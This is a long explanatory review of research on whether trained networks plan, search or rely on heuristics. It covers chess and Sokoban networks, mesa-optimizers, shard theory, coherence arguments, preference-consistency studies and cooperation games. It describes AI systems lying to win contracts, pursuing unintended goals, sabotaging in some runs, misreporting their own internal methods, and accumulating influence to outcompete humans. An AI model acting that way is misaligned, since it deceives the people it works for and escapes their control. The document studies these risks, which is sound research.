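The network had only one small problem to learn, and Nikankin and colleagues doubt that such findings extend to large models trained on general text. But Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report signs of a similar angle method in ordinary language models, including two of the four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. The two accounts may be compatible, since a neuron that responds to answers with a certain remainder could be one part of a method based on angles. Researchers therefore disagree, even for small sums, about whether to call what they find a bundle of heuristics or an algorithm.

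### Looking ahead inside a chess network

Chess is a better test for search because players know what search in chess involves. Leela Chess Zero's network still plays well without its search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether it does this by recognizing patterns or by considering future moves. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version does not. In each, the best line includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

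For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched activity from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time. The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important, even though no piece would arrive there for two moves. In the tenth layer, patching it reduced the odds of the right move, on average, by as much as a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent would. Among squares with no obvious role, patching the most influential one had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to only about 37 percent.

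One attention head often copies information from the square of a future move back to the square of the immediate move. Jenner and colleagues set a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the odds of the right move at least as much as a drop in its probability from 50 to 18 percent would. A probe could predict the player's next move after the immediate one with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

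Together, the three results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these positions. In Millidge's terms, training can amortize a search by storing part of its procedure as well as its results. But Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which looking ahead was likely to matter, and they followed only one line of play. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which search requires.

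*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in a network, though the fourth was near the limit of what a probe could detect. In a set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other. That comes closer to comparing options, but the effects varied greatly with the kind of position, so the network doesn't seem to apply one uniform search procedure.

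### When a habit overrides a calculation

Leela's network also contains heuristics that sometimes override its look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. Its rating was 351 using only the raw input and 2,268 after the last layer. In one example, it first preferred simple captures, then checks, and found the winning sacrifice only at the end.

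Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 other puzzles in which the network found the right move in a middle layer and then abandoned it, compared with 23,601 similar puzzles that it solved. Most of the abandoned moves sacrificed a piece, and in 68 percent of cases the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The look-ahead was working in these positions, according to the same tests Jenner and colleagues had used. In 97 percent of cases, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose.

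Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible because most sacrifices lose. They found that its last layers give increasing weight to factors such as the king's safety. When they adjusted the network's activity to counteract this, it found the right move in 71.7 percent of the cases where it had previously abandoned that move.

So a network can calculate correctly and still act on a habit. An AI might similarly work out that betraying someone would benefit it, yet keep its promise because a learned default had more influence on its choice. But the default in chess concerned safety, and a harsh default could just as easily override a calculation that favoured helping.

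The result also bears on whether training removes a heuristic once calculation makes it unnecessary. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full search from which Leela's network learns puts almost all its weight on the right move in these puzzles. So training was pushing against the habit in these positions, and yet the habit remained. Longer training or a larger network might remove it, but such positions are rare, and a habit that is right nearly everywhere else does little harm by being wrong in them.

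### Planning in puzzles and poems

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no search program attached. Unlike Leela's network, it can do several rounds of internal computation before each move.

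Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which the network would later push a box off it. The probes could recover whole routes before the network had moved, and the routes improved when the network had extra time before acting. When the researchers altered the internal representation of a route, the network often followed the altered route. The probes alone could not have shown that the network used these representations, since they might only have picked up a side effect of its decision.

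Writing a rhyming couplet also requires planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, used it to trace which internal features led to which outputs, and checked the results by changing those features in the real model. In one test, the first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

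The same model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining them gave 95. The paths resemble the partial clues that Nikankin and colleagues found, so the model used shortcuts for this sum even though it planned ahead in another task. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but its internal activity showed no sign of that method.

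Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also chose prompts they expected to be revealing, so we can't infer from their examples how often the model plans.

### Do the findings apply to the models of 2026?

The models in these studies are smaller or older than the leading models of 2026. Even Naganna and colleagues, writing in July 2026, used models that Meta released in 2024. One reason is that outside researchers can't examine a model's internals if the company keeps its parameters secret. The published tests also work best on problems with single-token answers.

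Finding an ability in a small network is better evidence about larger networks than finding that the ability is missing. Leela's network has 109 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model, and it learned to look ahead. This proves that ordinary training can produce look-ahead, so a larger network could learn it too. A small model's reliance on heuristics for subtraction doesn't prove that a much larger one relies on them. However, Nikankin and colleagues found similar results in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which suggests that size alone makes little difference over that range.

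Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbit test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Within one solar system, the force on a planet changes only with its distance from the star, so a model using Newton's law could have calculated the rest from a single known value. That law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, but they still didn't apply it. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and newer models may well do better.

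Reasoning models don't have to solve a whole problem in a single pass. A model that writes out a subtraction column by column can use a general method even if each step relies on heuristics, and it can also run a calculator. So a model could be a bundle of heuristics inside and still carry out a long calculation, just as a person with ordinary habits of thought can follow a recipe. Whether it would pursue one consistent goal through all its steps depends on how training shapes it.

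### What would show that a network calculates about people?

Suppose an AI agent that buys flour for a bakery has promised an order to a small supplier, and then a cheaper offer arrives. In one version, breaking the promise has no consequences for the bakery. In another, the supplier's sister runs the only firm that can repair the bakery's oven. A model with a fixed rule about promises, whether kind or ruthless, would act the same way in both versions, while a model that calculates might break the promise only in the first.

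Researchers would need more evidence than a difference in behavior, because the model might have learned to be careful whenever a repair firm comes up. They would also need a probe that could detect, before the model decides, what it expects the sister to do. Then they would have to patch in the expectation from the other version and see whether the decision changed. The effect would have to hold in many unfamiliar cases, including some where obvious cues point the wrong way.

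Researchers would also have to find out which consequences affect the model's decision, because evidence of calculation alone would not show whether it was calculating for others' benefit, like Hare's archangel, or for its own, like a con artist. A model might predict in detail how the supplier would react because it wants to avoid hurting her. If changing its forecast of her losses altered its choice, while changing its forecast of the bakery's losses did not, it would be calculating on her behalf.

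Chess networks already have to deal with another agent, since a good move depends on the opponent's reply. Yet neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that the square of the opponent's reply clearly influenced the network's choice. Cruz's probes detected information about the reply, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious in their puzzles. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's own move look worse, so there would be no reason for the network's choice to change. Their method may therefore be poorly suited to detecting predictions about an opponent.

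Researchers have studied whether language models keep track of what others believe, which is a simpler ability. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) found that probes could read from a model's activity whether a character in a story held a true or false belief. Altering that activity changed how well the model answered questions about characters' beliefs. A model would need this ability whether it was calculating its own advantage or trying to be considerate. No well-known study has combined the tests in the bakery example to find out whether a model uses its predictions about people to decide how to treat them. Asking the model is no substitute, because a model can be wrong about how it works, as Claude was when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

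## Does training turn heuristics into the consistent pursuit of a goal?

Trained networks contain shortcuts and some look-ahead, but the balance may change as developers train them further. Look-ahead might take over until the system resembles an ideal optimizer with a single goal, or the shortcuts might persist, each active in different situations. Daniel Filan asked Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, about this question on AXRP (2023), an AI safety research podcast. The episode's description contrasts "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A mishmash could also be ruthless, as a Go program's heuristics are, but we couldn't infer that from the theory of ideal choice, as the argument about kindness tries to do.

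### When training favours search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how search could arise inside a trained network. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a goal it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimizer, though its designer was. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for better parameters. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is called a "mesa-optimizer".

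Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to compare ruling out bad options during training, by tuning heuristics, with leaving that work to the network's own search. Suppose training can do P units of this work, where each unit halves the remaining options, and the network faces N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x units of search for itself uses up f(x) units of training. The rest goes into heuristics, spread over all N situations, while the network can apply its full search to whichever situation it is in. The best amount of search is

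x* = argmax over x of ( (P − f(x))/N + x )

For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Heuristic tuning per situation | Total | Total with heuristics alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, search adds almost nothing when there are ten kinds of situation, but training should put everything into search when there are two hundred. The result depends heavily on the assumption that no two kinds of situation share a policy. "Return what you borrow" works with thousands of different neighbours, so for someone following that rule they are closer to one situation than to thousands. An AI that runs a business, writes software and negotiates with strangers faces far more variety than that.

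Limits on computation, by contrast, favour heuristics. A network can search only as much as its hardware allows while it runs, and if training penalizes slow answers, it should favour heuristics already worked out during training. A preference for simple networks favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to store than every turn of one long maze. The ability to save intermediate results also favours search, and reasoning models have this ability because they can reread what they have written. Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that learning to predict people encourages search, because people plan, and a network that can represent their planning might reuse the same machinery for its own.

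None of this guarantees a single goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search produces coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Leela's chess network gives a reason to doubt that it is sufficient, because the network looks ahead but sometimes follows a heuristic instead.

### Byrnes on planners that learn from reward

A planner also needs a goal. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how an AI that works like a brain might behave, argues that if it learned its goals from reward, it would be ruthless by default. He has in mind a system that learns a model of the world, learns which situations tend to lead to reward, and chooses plans by predicting where they lead. Anything that isn't itself rewarded matters to such a system only as a means or an obstacle. People are similarly indifferent to most things, such as whether a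 tree has an even number of leaves. Byrnes therefore thinks compassion needs more explanation than indifference to other people. He thinks humans have compassion because evolution built social drives into the brain's reward system. A developer who rewards an AI for winning contracts has built in nothing similar, so the AI will lie whenever it predicts that lying wins more contracts.

Byrnes considers today's language models basically fine, mostly because they learned to imitate human writing. He expects that protection to weaken, because reinforcement learning, which trains a system through reward, will probably shape models more and more, and competing developers will want agents that are determined and willing to bend rules. He also expects a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all.

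One critic replied that models such as Claude already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions they picked up from somewhere, and that humans may also get much of their morality from culture. Byrnes answered that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. On his account, an AI without such drives could learn everything about human morality and still not care about it.

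Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on computing power. A slow planner with the same reward would be as callous as a fast one, only less effective, so he can expect ruthlessness without claiming that kindness is a substitute for calculation. But his conclusion requires that an agent trained on a reward that leaves people out will also have values that leave them out, and proponents of shard theory dispute this.

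### Shard theory and the diamond

Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. In this theory, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, rather than telling a learner what to want. If a person's reward system responds when a friend smiles, the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which influences decisions when friends are involved but has little influence on, say, a tax return.

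On this view, an AI that earned its rewards while dealing honestly with customers might come to value honest dealing, even if the reward only counted sales. It might equally come to value pressuring customers if it earned its rewards that way. So shard theory allows for kindness but doesn't predict it. Critics also complain that it doesn't explain how simple triggers, such as "if a diamond is near, go to it", grow into shards that can plan.

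Turner applied the theory to the problem of building an AI that makes diamonds. He proposed training it in situations involving diamonds until it acquired a strong diamond shard, which would then protect itself as the AI grew smarter. In reply, Soares argues in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that training only about diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. He says training that demands thought will also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently, and these may become goals too. The AI may also end up pursuing glittering things, or being near diamonds, instead of the existence of diamonds.

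Soares mainly worries about what happens when the AI becomes smart enough to notice conflicts among its shards. Human values often apply only in narrow settings. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that distant people matter more, or nearby people less, than it had seemed. Someone else might love mocking a rival group but feel faintly uneasy about it, and reflection may leave only the unease. Soares concludes that the result depends heavily on how a mind settles such conflicts, so nobody should count on "make diamonds" winning. He makes the same argument about kindness.

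Turner replied that an agent deciding mainly by what leads to more diamonds would reject a goal once it saw that adopting it would yield none. This is a good answer for a single, deliberate choice between goals, but a weaker one if values change through thousands of small revisions, most of them made while the agent is thinking about something else and the diamond shard is inactive. Physical minds are also bad at long forecasts, such as predicting the combined effect of those revisions.

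Both sides seem to expect some unification. Turner pictures a "values handshake", in which the shards combine into one stable goal, and at least one defender of shard theory has written that a wide range of minds made of shards would end up maximizing something. The two sides still disagree about whether the goal would be a compromise that includes the earlier shards or something the AI's developers never intended.

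### How many values could become one

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, described one way training could turn heuristics into the consistent pursuit of a goal in a 2023 essay on "value systematization". In this process, an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Scientists do the same with beliefs when they explain many separate regularities with a single law, and utilitarians do it with morality when they treat honesty, fairness and loyalty as ways of promoting happiness.

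Suppose Ana lends her ladder, keeps her promises and feeds the cat next door. She might decide that she does all three because she cares how her neighbours' lives go, and start helping with things she had previously ignored. Or she might decide that she does them to have a good reputation, and stop helping when nobody will find out. Both explanations fit her past behavior, so adopting a single goal to explain one's habits can make someone kinder or less kind. Ngo thinks this process is a plausible way for an AI to acquire broad goals that its developers did not intend.

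Ngo notes that simplifying values is in tension with preserving them, and how an agent balances the two would determine how far the simplification goes. Even when learning facts, networks don't always find the simpler account. The network that learned modular addition found it, but the one that learned planetary orbits never found Newton's law. Mistakes about values are harder to correct than mistakes about orbits, because no observation can show Ana which summary of her motives is right.

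### What the coherence argument proves

A more general argument is that capable agents will become consistent because inconsistency makes them lose resources. Suppose a collector prefers a ladder to a drill, a drill to a saw, and a saw to a ladder, and will always pay $1 to swap an item for one he prefers. If he starts with the ladder, a trader can sell him the saw for the ladder and $1, then the drill for the saw and $1, then the ladder for the drill and $1. The collector has his ladder back but is $3 poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. According to this argument, anyone who wants to be immune must avoid such cyclic preferences.

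In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of this kind chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Some AI safety researchers put the two together and expect competition and training to remove exploitable preferences from capable systems, leaving systems that look like expected utility maximizers.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that training will make a real system consistent. The collector loses money only if someone offers him those trades in that order, and he could notice after one round and refuse to continue. Training removes an inconsistency only if the inconsistency reduces reward in situations that come up during training. Consistency also takes work. An agent ranking 500 possible outcomes has 124,750 pairs to compare and more than 20 million sets of three that could contain a cycle,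 even if none of the outcomes involve uncertainty.

Having a utility function also doesn't mean much by itself. Hubinger and colleagues observe that anyone can describe a bottle cap as maximizing the goal of doing exactly what it does. A system that follows a thousand unrelated rules fits some utility function in the same trivial way. The theorem is informative only if the utility function is simple enough that we can use it to predict what the system will do next.

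The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that agents can avoid being exploited even if their preferences have gaps, meaning that they don't rank all their options in a single order. Suppose an agent prefers a new ladder to a used one but has no preference between either ladder and a bicycle. It might trade the new ladder for the bicycle, then the bicycle for the used ladder, and end up worse off. It can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up.

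Coherence doesn't determine what an agent wants. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), the economists James Andreoni and John Miller had people divide money between themselves and others, and varied how much the other person received for each dollar given up. Nearly all made choices that fit a consistent utility function, and for many that function included other people's gains. An AI that cares about its users would stop caring as it became more coherent only if something in the process favoured resolving conflicts among its preferences selfishly.

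### Are language models' preferences becoming consistent?

In Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, researchers looked for a single consistent ranking in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly made each model choose between two of them, swapping the order to cancel out any tendency to pick the first. Then they fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility and some random variation. The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

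P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result to a probability. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the language model should choose the better outcome about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fit this picture better. The probability of a cycle like the collector's among three outcomes fell below 1 percent in the largest models, compared with 25 percent if a coin toss settled every pair. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

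By this measure, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but larger models were more likely to rank outcomes that gave an AI coercive power as undesirable. Mazeika and colleagues therefore found that preferences became more consistent with scale, but found no general trend towards ruthlessness.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubted that such choices reveal stable values. They asked five leading models survey questions and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the responses by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to explain itself before rating two cover letters significantly changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

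They also repeated one of Mazeika and colleagues' most striking results, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When GPT-4o had to choose, it showed a preference among countries. When "no preference" was an option, it chose that in 100 percent of comparisons. That undermines the claim of a deep bias, but a model that always declares itself neutral is also perfectly consistent. GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that appears only when it is forced to choose, or it may have learned to claim neutrality, and the experiment can't distinguish these from real indifference.

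Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested newer models in *Incoherent Values?*. They reasoned that anyone who prefers saving a forest to restoring a museum should still prefer saving the forest if it also shelters rare birds. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Each model chose 20 times between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. For each alternative, a model passed if its preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent, although the models nearly always ranked the seven versions correctly when they compared them directly.

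| Model | Pass rate without reasoning (%) | Pass rate with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The mid-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, which counts against the claim that consistency simply grows with scale. Reasoning helped five of these six models, and it helped the GPT-5.4 family most.

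The test is strict, since one small dip among seven win rates counts as a failure. It can also be too generous, because a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements has a flat curve and passes. Ajayi and colleagues report that the curves for Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, were notably flat, so its score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. Models were most consistent about saving lives and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom, where the people who wrote their training text disagree.

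Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven recent models in four subject areas, and the rankings predicted an average of 94.4 percent of choices not used in the fitting. But it also reports that the models' preferences look orderly on a questionnaire but fail to work as incentives for their behavior. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the consistency Mazeika and colleagues found holds after translation into seven languages and changes of wording, yet argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Those were judgments about someone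 else's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about the models' own.

Mazeika and colleagues' method treats a cycle in a model's preferences as random noise around one true ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption. If a model chooses A over B in 70 percent of trials and B over C in 80 percent, then under any such noise model it should choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b broke this rule on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, by more than sampling noise would explain. Its choices are better explained by several rankings than by one. This is roughly what shard theory would predict, though the result covers only one small model answering one kind of question.

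Larger models give more orderly answers to forced choices than small ones did, and that trend needs explaining. But an agent pursuing one goal would keep pursuing it when the format, setting or stakes changed, and the measured consistency is weakest under those changes.

### Scattered errors or systematic ones?

Preferences on a questionnaire are a long way from actions, so Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined how models fail at tasks. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average behavior and the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another:

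error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose attempts vary widely but are right on average scores close to 1. If a misaligned AI steadily pursues the wrong goal, its errors should come mostly from bias.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. Errors were more scattered on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions might produce more scattered errors, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were much more scattered than shorter ones, but about as accurate.

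As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks learned which point to aim for faster than they learned to move towards it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

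The measure has a weakness as evidence for that. Suppose a model gets a four-option question right 70 percent of the time, and its error is measured with the Brier score, one of the three error measures in the study. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong answers, variance makes up 80 percent of its error. If it always makes the same mistake, variance still makes up 70 percent. An AI that behaved well in most runs and committed the same sabotage in the rest would therefore be scored as mostly incoherent.

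Error-incoherence is also a proportion, so it can rise even as a model becomes far more reliable. If total error falls from 1.0 to 0.1 while variance rises from 40 to 80 percent of it, the systematic part falls from 0.6 to 0.02 and the variance from 0.4 to 0.08.

Averaging the answers from E attempts also reduced scatter, cutting the variance to about 1/E of its original size without changing the bias. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits the gains from reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found. It is also compatible with longer-than-usual attempts being less consistent, since a model may reason for longer because it is already confused. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't average its actions, because it can't undo them. It can still average its plans before acting, if it has time.

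Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the training rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the systematic part of the error would come to dominate as models improve, because better training reduces the scatter and brings the model closer to the goal it was actually rewarded for. Byrnes's planner is such a case, so the study gives little reassurance about it.

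### Being better than humans is enough

Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's fears can accept nearly all of this evidence. To be dangerous, an AI only has to be better than humans at getting what it wants, whatever shortcuts it uses. Humans are inconsistent, forget things and rely on heuristics, yet they have driven many other species to extinction, often without intending to. The chess engine Stockfish beats every human even though it uses heuristics to decide which lines of play to skip.

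A modest advantage is usually enough to win a long contest. A player with a 60 percent chance of winning each independent round has about a 98 percent chance of winning most of 101 rounds. An AI that judged people slightly better than they judged it could accumulate money and influence over thousands of negotiations while making plenty of mistakes. Its inconsistencies would help humans only if humans could find and exploit them faster than the AI could correct them.

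This reply is convincing about danger, but if a superintelligence can keep its heuristics and still defeat humanity, then it doesn't need to replace them with calculation to be powerful, and kind ones could survive along with the rest. Any ruthlessness would have to come from what it wants or from which heuristics training gave it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes all argue that an AI would want the wrong things, but their arguments don't depend on its computing power.

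Accepting the reply also makes it somewhat harder to predict what a superhuman mind would do. We can work out what an ideal optimizer with a known goal would do, because it does whatever is best for that goal. A collection of good heuristics may have blind spots like KataGo's, and may treat people well in one setting and badly in another.

An AI whose aims changed with every new setting would have trouble using an advantage it gained on Monday for a purpose it held on Friday. To do so, it would need to keep a few aims consistent long enough to act on them, which is much less consistency than the coherence theorems describe. Developers already train for some of this consistency because customers want agents that can stay on a long task without supervision.

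## Do language models become less cooperative when they reason at length?

If people are kind because calculating is hard, a mind that can calculate more easily should be less kind. Researchers can roughly test this with language models by having a model either answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Most of these tests use games played for points, borrowed from experimental economics.

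### Fewer gifts after more thought

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether models, like the people in a much-debated 2012 experiment, cooperate more when they decide quickly. They used a public goods game in which four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or puts them all into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who contributes always loses 50 points, because she gets back only 50 of her own 100, while the other three gain 50 each. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

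GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. When Li and Shirado made it write out five or six steps first, it contributed about 60 percent less often, and with 15 steps it contributed only 33 times. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

They then compared models that answer immediately with reasoning models from the same developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, each of two players decides whether to give up 100 points so that the other receives 200. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. The table shows results first without reasoning, then with it, from 100 trials each.

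| Models | Points given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 49.6, then 42.0 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 47.3, then 29.7 | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 48.8, then 27.6 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off, then on | 41.0, then 32.1 | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |
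| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off, then on | 50.0, then 9.9 | 100, then 0 | 64, then 0 |

Every reasoning model cooperated less than its counterpart, but the size of the difference varied widely. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The results for Claude and Qwen are better evidence because each compares one model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude still cooperated 96 times.

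Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated only 3 times in the prisoner's dilemma, so quick responses aren't always kind. However, the cooperative choice was always "Option A", and Li and Shirado accept that future work should vary the order in case models favour one position.

The dictator game also gives some reason to doubt that reasoning made these models selfish. A selfish player would give nothing, because the partner can't respond, but o1 gave 42 points on average and gave nothing in only 16 percent of trials. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model refused 84 times to give up 100 points so that its partner could have 200. It may have been avoiding the risk of ending up with 0 points while its partner had 300. Or it may follow separate rules, such as sharing with someone who has nothing and defecting in anything that looks like a prisoner's dilemma.

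Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish others. In one game, a player takes points from someone else, and the model can spend 6 of its own points to remove 30 from that player, gaining nothing for itself. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. But DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart (100 times against 95).

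### Do developers matter more than reasoning?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models could see the results of every earlier round. Two models played both with and without reasoning, and they cooperated almost equally often either way. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without reasoning and 39.3 percent with it. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 28.5 and 26.5 percent.

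These rates are averages over ten kinds of game and many opponents, some of which always defect, so they aren't comparable with Li and Shirado's. Reasoning may also have mattered less because the games were repeated, and a partner who can retaliate gives a calculating player a reason to cooperate.

Cooperation differed far more between developers. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose among Google's Flash models from 8.3 to 56.8 percent over about the same period. Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or ability to reason.

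The evidence for that conclusion has two weaknesses. Affonso lists GPT-5 Nano as playing without thinking, but OpenAI sells it as a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned without showing it. The larger models also played each scripted opponent only once in each game. Still, cooperation rose in Google's models and fell in OpenAI's while both companies were making their models better at reasoning, so better reasoning can't have pushed cooperation in only one direction.

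In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the models played only once, all of them defected throughout, with or without reasoning first, so reasoning could not make them less cooperative.

One possible explanation is that training has moved the conclusion of earlier reasoning into the quick response, as AlphaGo Zero's training did with the results of its search, in which case defection would have become the heuristic. A simpler explanation is the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues refer to models "instructed with selfish goals", and a model that defects after such an instruction may only be following it.

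### Calculation or a remembered answer?

Introductions to game theory teach defection as the standard answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and language models have learned from many such texts. A model that writes "whatever the other player does, I earn more by defecting" may have compared the outcomes, or it may be repeating a familiar argument. If it is repeating the argument, its reasoning is itself cached computation, and Li and Shirado's experiment would show one stored pattern replacing another rather than calculation replacing kindness.

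Researchers can test this by changing the game so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) disguised a prisoner's dilemma as a choice between "Project Green" and "Project Blue". Both players earn 5 points if both choose Green and 3 if both choose Blue. If they choose differently, the player who chose Blue earns 7 and the other earns 2. It then changed the payoffs to make a "harmony game", in which Green is the better choice whatever the other player does.

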